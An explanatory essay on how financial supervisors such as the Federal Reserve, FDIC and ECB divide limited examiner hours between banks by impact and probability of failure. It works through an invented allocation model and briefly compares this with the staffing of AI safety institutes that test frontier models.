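# How supervisors divide scarce attention between firms, from banks to AI developers

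## Why supervisors ration their attention

Supervision is the continuing work of watching, examining and correcting individual firms on the public's behalf. Governments supervise banks, insurers, airlines and nuclear plants, and since 2023 several have set up bodies to test the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Few of these supervisors have enough skilled staff to look closely at every firm, so they ration their attention by sorting firms into tiers. They plan a different level of supervisory intensity for each tier, meaning how much staff time a firm gets and how often and how deeply staff examine it. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from banking, which has the longest written record.

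### What supervision is, and what it is not

Banks have supervisors because their failures hurt people who had no say in the risks. A bank's owners keep the profits from taking risks, while limited liability and deposit insurance push much of any loss onto others, and a big enough failure can damage the whole economy. Governments respond with both rules and supervision. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post by Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, distinguishes the two by the information they use. Rules rest on hard information, such as how much capital a bank holds. Supervisors also use soft information, such as whether the bank's risk managers are competent and whether the bank sidelines them in important decisions.

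Regulation means writing the rules that firms must follow. Supervision means going to a particular firm and finding out how it actually runs, including matters that no rule mentions. Supervisors look beyond the rules because, as the Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* puts it, "no set of rules can anticipate every possible risk". The same page compares supervisors to referees, who watch the play and warn the players but do not run the team. But a referee sees the whole of one match, while a bank supervisor has hundreds of banks to watch at once and can see only part of what they do.

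Enforcement is the use of legal force against a firm, through fines, public orders or limits on growth. *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators* (Perkins, 2020) lists it as a separate power, alongside writing rules and closing failed banks, though one agency often holds several of these powers. Supervisors usually start with a supervisory finding, which formally tells the firm to correct a fault and, in American banking, stays confidential. The Federal Reserve calls this a "matter requiring attention". A firm that ignores a finding can expect harsher measures, and *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the research, describes the escalation from private finding to public enforcement action.

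Auditing is the job most easily confused with supervision. An outside auditor, whom the firm pays, checks whether its accounts give a fair picture of a period that has already ended, while a supervisor wants to know whether the firm will still be sound next year. The two jobs overlap, though. Hirtle and Kovner cite a 1998 study by Berger and Davies, who found that bank examinations had an auditing effect because they changed the value banks reported for their loans. Examinations also turned up new information about a bank's condition, mostly at the weaker banks.

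### An examiner's week

Supervising a large bank is mostly reading and meetings. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the routine at the New York Fed, where each of the biggest firms has its own team. Team members read the bank's internal reports, some of which arrive daily, mainly to see what has changed. The team's financial analyst meets the bank's chief financial officer and senior staff, while others meet the heads of business lines or the internal auditors. They ask questions like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", and often put the same question to several managers, because answers that don't match can point to a problem. Most weeks they also compare notes with colleagues who cover the same specialty at other banks.

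When something looks wrong, the team may ask for extra data and test a sample of transactions, or it may open an examination, a planned inspection of the firm's records, risks and controls. An examination begins with a letter to the bank and a memo that sets its scope, and it ends with a closing meeting and a formal report. Senior staff review every stage. The process is slow, and Eisenbach and colleagues found that teams often preferred the less formal in-depth review because they could start it sooner.

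The New York Fed's time records for 2014 show that formal inspections took up a small share of staff time. Of the equivalent of 189 full-time staff working on the largest firms, 25 were on examinations of single firms, 21 on less formal deep reviews, and 30 on exercises that covered several banks. The remaining 113 were on routine monitoring and other work, some of it not supervision.

Examiners visit a small bank for a full examination and assess it as it stands on one date, rather than having a team follow it through the year. They spend the visit on balance sheets, loan files and the minutes of directors' meetings.

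### Why there are too few examiners

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's "significant" banks, mostly the large ones, while national authorities supervise the "less significant" ones under ECB oversight (ECB, *Organisation of supervision and oversight for less significant institutions*). After the 2025 assessment, there were 112 significant banks and 2,139 less significant ones (ECB, *Significance Assessment*, 2025).

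The New York Fed's teams for the largest firms averaged twelve people in 2014, plus an average of nine risk specialists. Assigning twelve people to each of those 2,139 smaller banks would take more than 25,000 examiners. Hirtle and Kovner report that the whole Federal Reserve has about 3,700 professional supervisory staff. A savings bank with a few branches doesn't need twelve examiners, but the gap is too wide for any plausible budget to close.

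US bank supervisors have recently been shrinking their staffs. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, lost 20 percent of its staff in 2025, going from over 6,300 people to just over 5,000. Another 17 percent of the remaining staff could retire during 2026, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026), which is also the source of the 2025 figures. The FDIC says that it will have enough examiners for every full examination the law requires, and that it has fewer banks to examine than it used to. Banking Dive reported that the Federal Reserve plans to shrink its supervision and regulation division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026. Most Federal Reserve examiners work outside that division, at the regional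 Reserve Banks, so the planned cut is a smaller share of the Federal Reserve's total supervisory staff than those figures suggest.

Higher pay in the private sector, the usual explanation, only partly accounts for why supervisors lose examiners. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Financial Examiners* page gives median pay of $151,360 for examiners in the federal government in May 2025, against $124,380 in the securities industry and $80,240 at banks and other lenders. But these medians cover only people employed as examiners, so they leave out the salary a bank could offer a good examiner to become a risk manager.

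Departures are concentrated among the people an agency has just finished paying to train. Examiners with two years of training left the FDIC at a rate of 15.4 percent, compared with 4.3 percent for other staff with the same service, according to regreport.info's *Report finds workplace environment in wake of sexual harassment charges examiner attrition* (2024). A commentator quoted in American Banker thought that people with two or three years' service were the most likely to leave for more money. Pay may not be the only reason people leave the FDIC, where more than a third of respondents to a staff survey said they had experienced or witnessed harassment.

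Some skills are scarcer than others. In 2025 the inspector general was worried about losing examiners with advanced IT skills, who examine the most complex banks, Banking Dive reported. An agency can't replace them quickly, because a new FDIC examiner trains for about three years. Someone hired after a bank failure won't be ready in time to help with that crisis.

Supervisors also need time to learn a firm, and they deliberately give up some of that knowledge by rotating staff. The Federal Reserve Board requires the head of each large-bank team to move on within five years, so that they don't come to see things the bank's way. At the New York Fed, the average stay was only about 2.3 years, while the bank's own managers may have been at the bank for twenty.

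Even a supervisor with unlimited staff would have a reason to limit its supervision. Banks pay fees to their supervisors and spend money responding to them, and Perkins notes that these costs can reduce the credit banks supply.

### Which firms, how deeply, how often

A supervisor with a fixed staff has to choose which firms to watch, how deeply to look at each, and how often to come back. The law sometimes limits these choices. American bank supervisors must carry out a full on-site examination of every bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months for banks that have less than $3 billion in assets and meet some other conditions. They can still choose how closely to look at each bank and what to do between the required examinations. Supervisors without such a law may never visit most of the firms they oversee.

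Supervisors can change the depth and frequency of their examinations separately, and the FDIC's recent cuts include examples of each. For banks with between $10 billion and $30 billion in assets, it planned fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners, which reduces the depth of supervision. For most banks with between $350 million and $3 billion in assets, it made consumer-protection examinations less frequent.

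However a supervisor economises, some firms get fewer hours. The Liberty Street Economics post measured this with records of the hours that Federal Reserve examiners worked. After the 2008 financial crisis, banks with more than $10 billion in assets received 65 percent more attention than before, and small banks received 19 percent less. On a smaller scale, when banks in one Federal Reserve district got into trouble, the extra hours spent on them came from small banks, while large banks kept theirs.

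### Impact and probability

To decide which firms lose hours, a supervisor needs a way to rank them, and the two obvious measures are impact and probability of failure. Impact is the harm that would follow if a firm failed or caused an accident, regardless of how likely that is. Probability of failure is the chance that either happens over a given period, such as a year. Eisenbach and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve's policy for large firms addresses both, aiming to make a firm less likely to fail and to limit the damage if it does.

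Two invented banks illustrate how firms can rank differently by impact and by probability of failure. Harbour Bank has four million customers and handles card payments for a third of the country's shops. It is well run, and its chance of failing this year is 1 in 1,000, but a failure would cost everyone else £20 billion. Moss Lane Savings has 9,000 customers and has lent nearly all its money to local builders. Its chance of failing this year is 1 in 20, and the damage would be £40 million. Harbour's failure would do 500 times as much damage, but Moss Lane is 50 times as likely to fail.

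Multiplying the chance of failure by the resulting loss gives an expected loss of £20 million a year for Harbour and £2 million for Moss Lane, which suggests watching Harbour. But if Harbour's true chance of failing is 1 in 20,000, its expected loss drops to £1 million and Moss Lane ranks first. No examiner can reliably tell a 1-in-1,000 bank from a 1-in-20,000 bank, so the ranking is only as reliable as the least certain number used to calculate it.

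Impact is also easier to estimate than probability. A supervisor can estimate impact fairly well without visiting the firm, using the size of its balance sheet and the services it provides. Probability depends much more on soft information, which supervisors get by spending hours at the firm, and even then a troubled bank can seem healthy or a healthy one troubled. So ranking firms by probability uses up some of the attention that the ranking is supposed to allocate.

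### The same shortage in AI

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Names vary by country and have changed over time; the British one is now the AI Security Institute. These bodies concentrate on frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so the set changes as newer models overtake older ones. Much of their best-known work is pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its developer releases it.

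The institutes are short of people for much the same reasons as bank supervisors. To judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, a tester has to know both the subject and how to get the most out of the model, and the developers recruit from the same small pool. Testers' knowledge also goes out of date faster, because a developer may replace its best model within months, while a bank changes little from one year to the next. The institutes have to choose which models to test, how deeply and how often. They can still consider impact and probability, but nobody has a record of serious AI accidents comparable to the long history of bank failures that bank supervisors can learn from.

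The New York Fed's teams can demand any report a supervised bank produces, and the bank cannot decline an examination. Most AI safety institutes, by contrast, test with the developer's consent and cannot stop a release. The developer therefore has a say in whether its model is tested and for how long. If it refuses, the institute can test the public version after release or assign its staff to a developer that agreed.

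## How to divide supervisory hours between firms: a simple model

Supervisors can rank firms by multiplying each firm's impact by its chance of failure. To decide how many hours each firm should get, they also need a guess about what an hour of supervision achieves. The simplest useful guess is that each extra hour achieves a little less than the one before. An examiner's first day at a bank may turn up a loan nobody has checked in years, while the fortieth mostly confirms what the team already knows.

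### The rule

Write Lᵢ for the expected loss from firm i if nobody supervises it, meaning its impact times its unsupervised probability of failure. Write hᵢ for the hours a week that firm i receives, and suppose those hours cut the expected loss to Lᵢ·exp(−k·hᵢ), where k is the effectiveness of an hour. With k = 0.1, each hour removes about 9.5 percent of whatever loss remains. A supervisor with H hours a week then has this problem:

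minimise Σ Lᵢ·exp(−k·hᵢ), subject to Σ hᵢ = H and no hᵢ below zero

Suppose the last hour at one firm prevents £150,000 of expected loss and the last hour at another prevents £100,000. Moving an hour from the £100,000 firm to the £150,000 firm gains roughly £50,000, so the supervisor hadn't found the best split. When no such move helps any more, the last hour does equal good at every supervised firm. The good done by the last hour at firm i is k·Lᵢ·exp(−k·hᵢ). Call the common value λ, set the two equal, and solve for the hours:

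hᵢ = (1/k)·ln(k·Lᵢ/λ), or zero where that is negative

The formula turns negative when k·Lᵢ is smaller than λ, which means even the first hour at that firm would do less good than the last hour elsewhere. The supervisor finds λ by starting with a value so high that no firm gets any hours and lowering it until the hours add up to H. The final λ is how much one more hour would reduce the total loss. Economists call it the shadow cost of hours, and it rises as hours get scarcer.

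The same rule applies to searching for lost ships. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces the theory to a US Navy group that looked for efficient ways to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Searchers divide the sea into cells, estimate the probability that each cell contains the ship, and assume diminishing returns to searching any one cell. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains the solution as gradually reducing the lowest rate of return the searcher will accept, just as the supervisor lowers λ.

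### Three invented firms

All the figures in this example are invented. A supervisor has 30 hours a week to divide between three firms, Ashby, Brook and Crane, and k is 0.1 for each hour. Ashby's failure would cost £900 million and has a 1 percent chance of happening this year. Brook's would cost £90 million, with a 4 percent chance, and Crane's £10 million, with a 10 percent chance. Without supervision, the expected losses are therefore £9 million, £3.6 million and £1 million a year.

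| How the supervisor splits 30 hours | Ashby | Brook | Crane | Expected loss left (£ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.6 |
| Equally | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5.00 |
| In proportion to impact | 27 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 4.32 |
| In proportion to expected loss | 19.9 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 3.67 |
| Best split | 19.6 | 10.4 | 0 | 3.54 |

Crane has the highest chance of failing but gets no hours, because the first hour there would prevent about £100,000 of loss a year, while the last hour at Ashby or Brook prevents about £127,000. Crane would get attention only if the supervisor had at least about 35 hours a week.

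Splitting hours by impact alone does badly because it gives Ashby 27 hours, well past the point where more hours there help much, and leaves Brook almost unwatched. Splitting them in proportion to expected loss needs no calculus and comes within 4 percent of the best result. Most of the gain over splitting by impact comes from taking probability into account at all.

The probabilities are guesses. Hong proves that a search plan that maximises the searcher's own estimate of success can do worse, at every moment, than some other plan, because the estimate may be wrong. In the invented example, moderate errors cost little, though large ones could be expensive. If Crane's true chance of failing were 20 percent instead of 10, giving it no hours would cost only about £110,000 a year more than the best split.

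### The cost of delay

Suppose Crane's impact grows tenfold, to £100 million, while its chance of failure stays at 10 percent. Its unsupervised expected loss becomes £10 million, the largest of the three. If the supervisor keeps the old timetable, the total expected loss is £12.5 million a year. The new best split gives Ashby about 12.7 hours, Brook 3.5 and Crane 13.8, and reduces the loss to £7.6 million.

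The difference of about £5 million a year is the cost of delay, or roughly £400,000 for each month before the supervisor moves the hours. The supervisor can avoid it without extra staff by noticing the growth and acting on it. Even after the move, the supervisor is worse off than before, because Crane's growth has doubled λ, the value of an extra hour, to about £253,000.

Ashby and Brook each give up 6.9 hours to Crane, which is about a third of Ashby's supervision and two thirds of Brook's. That partly fits the Federal Reserve's habit of taking hours from small banks when a district is in trouble. But the large banks there lost no hours, which the model predicts only if an hour at a large firm is worth more than the formula assumes.

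### What the model leaves out

In the model the supervisor knows every L in advance, but real supervisors learn it partly by supervising. According to the Liberty Street Economics post, monitoring a bank gives supervisors a more reliable signal about it and discourages it from taking excessive risk. Supervisors get neither benefit from a firm they give zero hours. A supervisor following the best split would therefore be slowest to notice growth at Crane, which gets no hours. A sensible supervisor would reserve some hours for firms that don't seem to deserve them, and more where firms change quickly.

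Firms also react to how a supervisor allocates its hours. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models an overseer who pays several contractors, wants them to spend money on safety, and has a limited number of inspectors. When accidents are rare enough, a share of the proceeds can't persuade contractors to be safe unless they also face some chance of inspection, because they would rather risk an accident. In a case study of firms that differed only in how much they cost to inspect, the overseer could do best by ignoring many of the expensive ones. A firm can therefore escape attention by making itself harder to inspect, and a bank with chaotic records might do so unintentionally.

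Deterrence can also have a threshold, which the smooth curve in the simple model lacks. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), if the audit budget is too small, everyone misreports and claims to belong in the top category. Extra audits don't make reports more honest until the budget reaches that threshold. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) recovers the equal-good rule for audits that work by deterrence, dividing a shared budget so that the last dollar deters equally everywhere. But when the ways of gaming the audits overlap, finding the exact best split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

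A supervisor also needs time to get to know a firm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first four hours a week at any firm go on reading its reports and following its staff changes, and do no good by themselves. After Crane's growth, the 3.5 hours that the formula gives Brook would achieve nothing. The best plan now drops Brook and gives Ashby about 14.5 hours and Crane 15.5. Fixed hours like these push a supervisor toward watching fewer firms, but properly. The answer is simpler when the job is a set of separate one-off checks with different costs. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of American tax audits, shows that the tax authority collects most by ranking cases by return per dollar of audit cost and working down the list until the money runs out.

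Finally, the model adds up losses as if each firm failed alone. The working paper behind the Liberty Street Economics post includes damage to the rest of the economy that grows with the size of the failed bank, and a supervisor can similarly count that damage in a firm's impact. But this doesn't help much when one cause, such as a fall in house prices, threatens fifty small banks together. Each bank might rank too low to get any hours, even though the group would be worth watching.

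### The model fitted to Federal Reserve hours

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, who wrote that post, later estimated a richer version of the model from real supervisory hours in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022). They assume that supervisors divide a fixed number of hours to minimise the chance of distress across all their banks, giving some banks more weight than others. They then infer those weights from the hours.

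Their 2021 manuscript describes the weekly time logs of Federal Reserve examiners from 1998 to 2014. The logs cover about 770 bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, each with at least $1 billion in assets. Companies with less than $10 billion each received an average of 314 hours a year, about a sixth of one examiner's working year. Larger companies each received an average of 6,868 hours, the work of between three and four examiners.

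A bank with 10 percent more assets received nearly 10 percent more supervisory hours. But the authors estimate that supervision has economies of scale, so a bank that is 10 percent larger needs only about 6 percent more hours to get the same reduction in risk. They infer from the extra hours that supervisors care disproportionately about trouble at large banks, which makes sense if big failures spread.

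Risk also had a strong effect on hours. Examiners rate each company from 1 (soundest) to 5, and a company rated 3 received about 3.7 times the hours of one the same size rated 1. The authors calculate that weak banks should have received still more, because hours do the most good there. They suggest that supervisors may exaggerate the small risks at sound banks or underestimate the large ones at weak banks. The evidence that hours responded too little to risk is shakier, because the estimated average reduction in severe stress from a full response isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

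These weights also depend on the assumption that supervisors already divided their hours as well as they could, given what they cared about. If examiners visited some banks out of habit, the habit would show up in the estimates as a preference. The authors attribute the weights to a mixture of law, guidance and push-and-pull with the banks.

Measuring what an hour achieves was harder. Examiners spend more hours on troubled banks, so a plain comparison makes supervision look useless. Eisenbach and colleagues instead used changes in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own condition, such as those caused by a heavy workload at other banks in the same district. They estimated that doubling the hours spent on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress (failure or a rating of 4 or 5) the next year by 2.3 percentage points, against an average chance of 5.3 percent. The effect was close to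 zero for the soundest banks and about 8 percentage points for those rated 3 or worse.

### Scarcity before and after 2008

The Federal Reserve moved hours from small banks to large ones after 2008, even though it was increasing its supervisory staff by about half. For banks of a given size and rating, hours fell by an estimated 20 percent or more at companies with less than $10 billion in assets, and rose by about 90 percent at larger companies relative to the small ones.

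They then calculated what would have happened without this shift. Severe stress would have been slightly more common at large companies, by 0.12 percentage points, and much less common at small ones, by 1.1 points. The shift made distress more likely on average across all companies, but made almost no difference when companies are weighted by assets. Whether it was a mistake depends on how much worse one large failure is than several small ones with the same total assets, and they decline to put a figure on that.

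The authors measure scarcity by the shadow cost, the λ of the simple model. It rose by more than 50 percent between 2006 and 2009, stayed high through 2011, and returned to roughly its 2006 level only in 2014. The work grew quickly as ratings worsened and firms such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley came under Federal Reserve supervision for the first time, while new staff arrived gradually. The authors estimate that bank distress would have been about 10 percent lower during the crisis and its aftermath if the 2014 level of staffing had been in place from 2007. That difference reflects a delay in hiring supervisors, not in moving them between firms.

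Hours were also scarcer in some Federal Reserve districts than in others. Each of the twelve districts has its own examiners, and 95 percent of the hours spent on a bank came from its own district. A bank got fewer hours when other banks in its district needed more attention, but trouble in other districts made no clear difference. This breaks the equal-good rule, because some hours could have done more good in another district but were not moved there. The five or so largest banks in each district also received 86 percent more hours than banks of the same size and rating elsewhere, apparently because of their rank by size within the district.

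The authors estimate that pooling staff nationally would have cut the asset-weighted chance of severe stress, which was 3.4 percent, by only about a quarter of a percentage point. They found no clear gain in the simple average. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). If examiners can move freely within a region, the Fed could achieve some of the gain from national pooling.

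The paper ends with a rough calculation of whether more supervision would pay for itself. Raising the budgets of the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank supervisors by 1 percent would cost $47 million a year and, by the paper's estimate, save about $270 million in expected bankruptcy costs. The savings look too high because the calculation applies the average fall in failure risk, which mostly reflects small banks, to all $19 trillion of assets, which mostly belong to large ones. In the paper's data, the chance of failure is 0.53 percent for the average company but only 0.08 percent when weighted by assets. Shrinking the benefit in the same ratio brings it down to about $40 million, close to the cost. But bankruptcy costs leave out the damage a failure does to everyone else, so the true benefit could still be much larger.

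## Sorting banks by fixed criteria: the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank uses a short list of legal criteria to separate the significant banks, which it supervises directly, from the less significant ones. It can mostly check these criteria from balance sheets and national statistics, so it avoids most of the work of estimating an expected loss for every bank.

The criteria come from Article 6 of the Single Supervisory Mechanism (SSM) Regulation, a 2013 EU law available on EUR-Lex. The SSM is the joint system of the ECB and the national supervisors. The ECB's SSM Framework Regulation (*Regulation 468/2014*) sets out the detailed methods.

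### The criteria in order

Every bank starts as less significant. Supervisors then check five criteria in a fixed order, and one is enough to move the bank up.

The first criterion is size. A bank is significant if its total assets exceed €30 billion at the end of the year. The figure covers the whole banking group, including its subsidiaries and branches outside the SSM countries. If the group qualifies, so does every bank in it, which is why the ECB's 112 significant groups contain 820 separate entities. A savings bank with three branches can come under the ECB because a large group owns it, while an independent bank ten times as big stays with its national supervisor.

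A bank also qualifies if its assets equal at least 20 percent of its country's GDP, provided they come to at least €5 billion. In practice, this test matters only in economies with GDP below €150 billion, because above that level a fifth of GDP is more than €30 billion, and a bank that big already qualifies on size. Where GDP is below €25 billion, the threshold is the €5 billion minimum. In its 2025 review, the ECB found that banking groups in Malta, Slovenia and Lithuania newly met this test, though it was already supervising all three on other grounds.

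The ECB can judge a bank important to an economy even if it is below that ratio. It considers how much a particular industry depends on the bank, how closely the bank is tied to the rest of the economy, whether other banks could replace it, and how complex it is. A national supervisor can nominate a bank for this treatment.

The cross-border criterion applies to groups with more than €5 billion in assets and banking subsidiaries in at least two other SSM countries. More than 20 percent of the group's assets or liabilities must also be with customers and counterparties in SSM countries other than its own. The ECB may decline to classify a group as significant even if it meets these conditions.

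The public assistance criterion makes a bank significant when a government asks the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, to support it directly. It is the only criterion that responds to trouble at a bank, and it applies only once the trouble is bad enough to need a rescue.

The three largest banks in each country normally count as significant, however small they are, so the ECB directly supervises some banks in every participating country.

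The ECB sorts banks mainly by size. Its *Supervisory Banking Statistics, Third quarter 2025* (2025) list 111 significant banks, of which only 16 had less than €30 billion in assets. Another 47 had between €30 billion and €100 billion, and the average across all 111 was about €233 billion. Because these banks' failures would do very different amounts of damage, significant status alone is a poor guide to how many hours of supervision a bank should get. The sharp cutoff has been more useful to economists, who can compare lending and risk at banks on either side of it.

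### Moving up and moving down

National supervisors check at least once a year whether any of their banks has met a criterion, and the ECB checks whether its own banks still do. According to the ECB's *Assessing the significance of banks*, the annual review starts in June and ends in September or October, and changes usually take effect the following January. The review is slow to register a bank's growth because it uses accounts from the end of the previous year. If a bank passed €30 billion in January 2026, this would first appear in its accounts for the end of 2026, which would be reviewed in the summer of 2027. The ECB would normally take over in January 2028.

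The ECB can move faster. A merger, the sale of a large business or a comparable event triggers a separate review, and the ECB may look at a bank's status whenever it receives relevant information. But ordinary growth in deposits and loans isn't on the list of events that trigger a review.

A bank takes longer to lose significant status than to gain it. It loses the status only after three consecutive calendar years in which it meets none of the criteria. If it received direct support from the rescue fund, the three years start when it has paid everything back. The Irish bank permanent tsb lost its significant status in the 2018 review after completing the three years. The ECB can waive the waiting period in exceptional circumstances, such as a merger or a break-up.

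The SSM Regulation allows a change of status only for "substantial and non-transitory" reasons. Without some rule like this, a bank whose assets hover around €30 billion could change supervisors every year, and each change takes a lot of work. The outgoing supervisor has to write a report on the bank's history and risks. A bank moving to ECB supervision also goes through a stress test and an asset quality review, which checks whether its loans are worth the value recorded in its accounts. In 2025 the ECB finished one of these reviews, in Austria, and had four more under way in Germany and the Netherlands.

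The drawback is that supervisors spend some hours on banks that no longer seem to need them. That seems a reasonable trade, since a bank that is shrinking quickly often needs close supervision.

### The bank that wanted to stay with its national supervisor

Even if a bank meets a criterion, the ECB can leave it with its national supervisor when "particular circumstances" make it inappropriate to classify the bank as significant. The ECB gives the example of a very small bank that qualifies.

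Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a bank owned by the German state of the same name, tried to use this exception. In 2014 the ECB told the bank that its size made it significant. The bank replied that direct ECB supervision was unnecessary because German supervisors could do the job. The ECB's internal review board sided with the ECB that November, and the EU's General Court dismissed the bank's case in 2017. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the final ruling on 8 May 2019, in *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019).

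The bank relied on proportionality, the principle that EU bodies should do no more than their aims require. It argued that it should count as less significant if national supervision would work at least as well. The judges read the exception as covering only cases where national supervisors would achieve the law's aims better than the ECB. In their reading, the law gives the ECB responsibility for all banks in the system, and national supervisors carry out part of that work for the smaller ones. The bank was therefore wrong to treat national supervision as the default and expect the ECB to justify departing from it.

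The bank also complained that such a case was impossible to prove. The Court of Justice answered that nothing had stopped the bank from offering evidence. On this point, the bank had offered only a general statement that its dealings with several legal frameworks and authorities made national supervision better.

The ECB had also argued that a bank's risk profile is irrelevant to its status, which is the clearest sign that the threshold sorts banks by impact and ignores their probability of failure. The drawback is that a safe bank with €31 billion in assets goes into the upper tier while a reckless one with €29 billion stays out. The advantage is that the ECB doesn't have to argue about risk with every bank that would prefer a different supervisor. It can also spend fewer hours on a safe bank in the upper tier, so the ruling determines who supervises the bank but not how intensively.

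### Taking over a smaller bank

The ECB can also take over direct supervision of a bank that meets none of the criteria, if this is necessary to apply high supervisory standards consistently. It can act on its own initiative after consulting the national supervisor, or at that supervisor's request. The Framework Regulation lists some factors, including whether the bank is close to meeting a criterion, how closely it is linked to other banks, and whether the national supervisor has ignored the ECB's instructions. The list is open-ended, but indirect public assistance is the only listed factor that concerns a bank getting into trouble.

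One use of this power is to start supervising a bank before it grows enough to meet the ordinary criteria. When a large international group moves business into the euro area, this can spare a national supervisor from learning the bank and then handing it over a year or two later. The ECB took on RBS Holdings in the Netherlands and Revolut in Lithuania this way, and by the 2025 review both had grown enough to qualify. It used the same power to keep supervising Artea bankas, also in Lithuania, which had previously qualified as one of the country's three largest banks.

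PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, was already in difficulty when the ECB took over its supervision in the spring of 2019 at the Latvian supervisor's request. In August the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. A new team that takes over at that stage has very little time to learn about the bank, and may at most be able to reach an unwelcome decision sooner.

### What significant status brings

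Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team of staff from the ECB and the national supervisors of the countries where the bank operates. When Bulgaria's central bank joined the system, for example, its supervisors joined the existing teams for the Belgian, Greek and Italian groups that owned three Bulgarian banks. A fourth bank, DSK, belonged to a Hungarian group outside the system, so the ECB set up a new team for it.

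In the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process, the team reviews the bank's risks, scores it, and can require it to hold extra capital. According to the ECB's annual report on supervision (ECB, 2026), the amount of work depends on a bank's size and complexity, its importance to the financial system and its risk profile. Stable, simpler banks may get fewer or less frequent assessments. The ECB therefore sorts banks first by impact, using fixed rules, and then uses judgement to adjust for the risk of failure within each tier.

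Separately, the ECB launched 163 on-site inspections at significant banks in 2025, about one and a half per bank. It also launched 77 investigations of internal models, the formulas that large banks use to calculate how much capital they need. These made up nearly a third of the 240 inspections and investigations, and more than 90 percent of them happened because a bank had asked for approval of a new or changed model, rather than because a ranking by risk had put that bank first.

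In 2016, the European Court of Auditors criticised the staffing of the new system. It found that the ECB had set its staff numbers without analysing the work in detail and relied heavily on national authorities to staff inspections.

Spending gives a rough idea of how attention divides between the tiers. In 2025 the ECB spent €346.3 million on directly supervising significant banks and €16.2 million on overseeing less significant ones. That is about €3.1 million for each significant bank and less than €9,000 for each less significant one, counting a group as one bank. A further €327.3 million went on shared work such as policy and specialist services. These figures cover only the ECB's costs. National supervisors pay for the day-to-day supervision of the smaller banks, so the real gap in spending is narrower.

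### The ranking below the line

There are 2,139 less significant banks, or 1,828 if each group is counted once, and 77 percent of the 1,828 are in Germany and Austria. Many are regional savings or cooperative banks. Less significant banks hold about 15 percent of the system's banking assets, but their share ranges from 1.5 percent in France to more than a third in Germany, Austria, Luxembourg and Malta.

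The ECB issues guidelines and general instructions to the national supervisors, asks them for information about their work, and can carry out its own bank inspections. It also decides on licences for all banks, whatever their status.

Because 1,828 banks are still too many to treat alike, supervisors rank them again, by their impact on the financial system and their risk profile. Once a year they list the "high-impact" banks in each country, based on size, importance to the economy, cross-border activity and business model, plus a minimum level of coverage for each country. In January 2026 the list had 105 banks, fewer than 6 percent of the total. Because of the minimum, a bank can be high-impact in one country when a similar bank elsewhere would not be. Like the three-largest rule, the minimum gives up some efficiency so that no country's banks go without attention.

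### Greensill Bank and the €30 billion line

Greensill Bank, in Bremen, Germany, had less than €1 billion in assets at the end of 2018 and about €4.5 billion two years later. It raised much of its money from savers through online deposit platforms, and a large part of its lending was tied to one group of steel companies, GFG Alliance. Its supervisor was BaFin, the German financial regulator. In March 2021 BaFin froze the bank's business after a special audit in which the bank could not prove the existence of some debts it had recorded as bought from GFG. The bank was insolvent within weeks. Deposit protection schemes repaid most savers, but dozens of German towns had deposited money that the schemes did not cover.

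Greensill did not come close to meeting any of the ECB's criteria. Its assets were 15 percent of the size threshold. They were far below a fifth of Germany's GDP, which is more than €600 billion, and below the €5 billion minimum for both the national-importance and cross-border criteria. It was also nowhere near being one of Germany's three largest banks. The listed factors for taking over a bank's supervision gave the ECB little reason to act, because the first is whether the bank is close to meeting the criteria.

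Given the line's purpose, this was arguably the right answer. The failure was painful for the people and towns involved, but it did not threaten the euro area's banking system. It is also far from clear that the ECB would have done better. Before the bank failed, BaFin had already ordered the audit that exposed the missing evidence. It is harder to say whether BaFin looked early enough, given how fast the bank had grown and how much it depended on one group of borrowers.

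Greensill was a real bank that grew fast, like Crane in the invented example. The €30 billion line is based on a bank's size, not its growth, so a warning based on growth has to come from supervision below the line. The ECB now runs an exercise to find less significant banks whose main businesses are growing fast, and it is working with national supervisors on a common approach to banks that depend heavily on one funding channel. Both would have been relevant to Greensill, but the ECB or a national supervisor still has to spend time on the banks that such checks identify.

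### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The ECB is trying to free up staff time by doing less routine work on significant banks. Its teams no longer reassess every part of a bank's risk profile every year. In 2025 they spread 75 percent of the annual review's elements over several years. They also finished the review six weeks earlier than before. Supervisors follow up on severe findings closely, while banks can confirm online that they have fixed minor ones.

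Further cuts to routine work are due in 2026. The ECB has introduced a fast track for standard securitisations, in which banks pass the risk of bundled loans to investors, and it planned another for simple changes to a bank's capital. On-site inspections are to become shorter and more targeted, with shorter reports.

It's harder to tell how much time has moved. The ECB's spending on inspections rose from €84.1 million in 2024 to €104.5 million in 2025, but €16.7 million of that rise came from reclassifying costs that the ECB had previously counted as off-site work. New duties also absorb some of the savings. An EU law on banks' digital resilience, which took effect in 2025, gave the ECB the job of overseeing tests in which hired hackers attack a bank's systems, and it needed extra staff for this.

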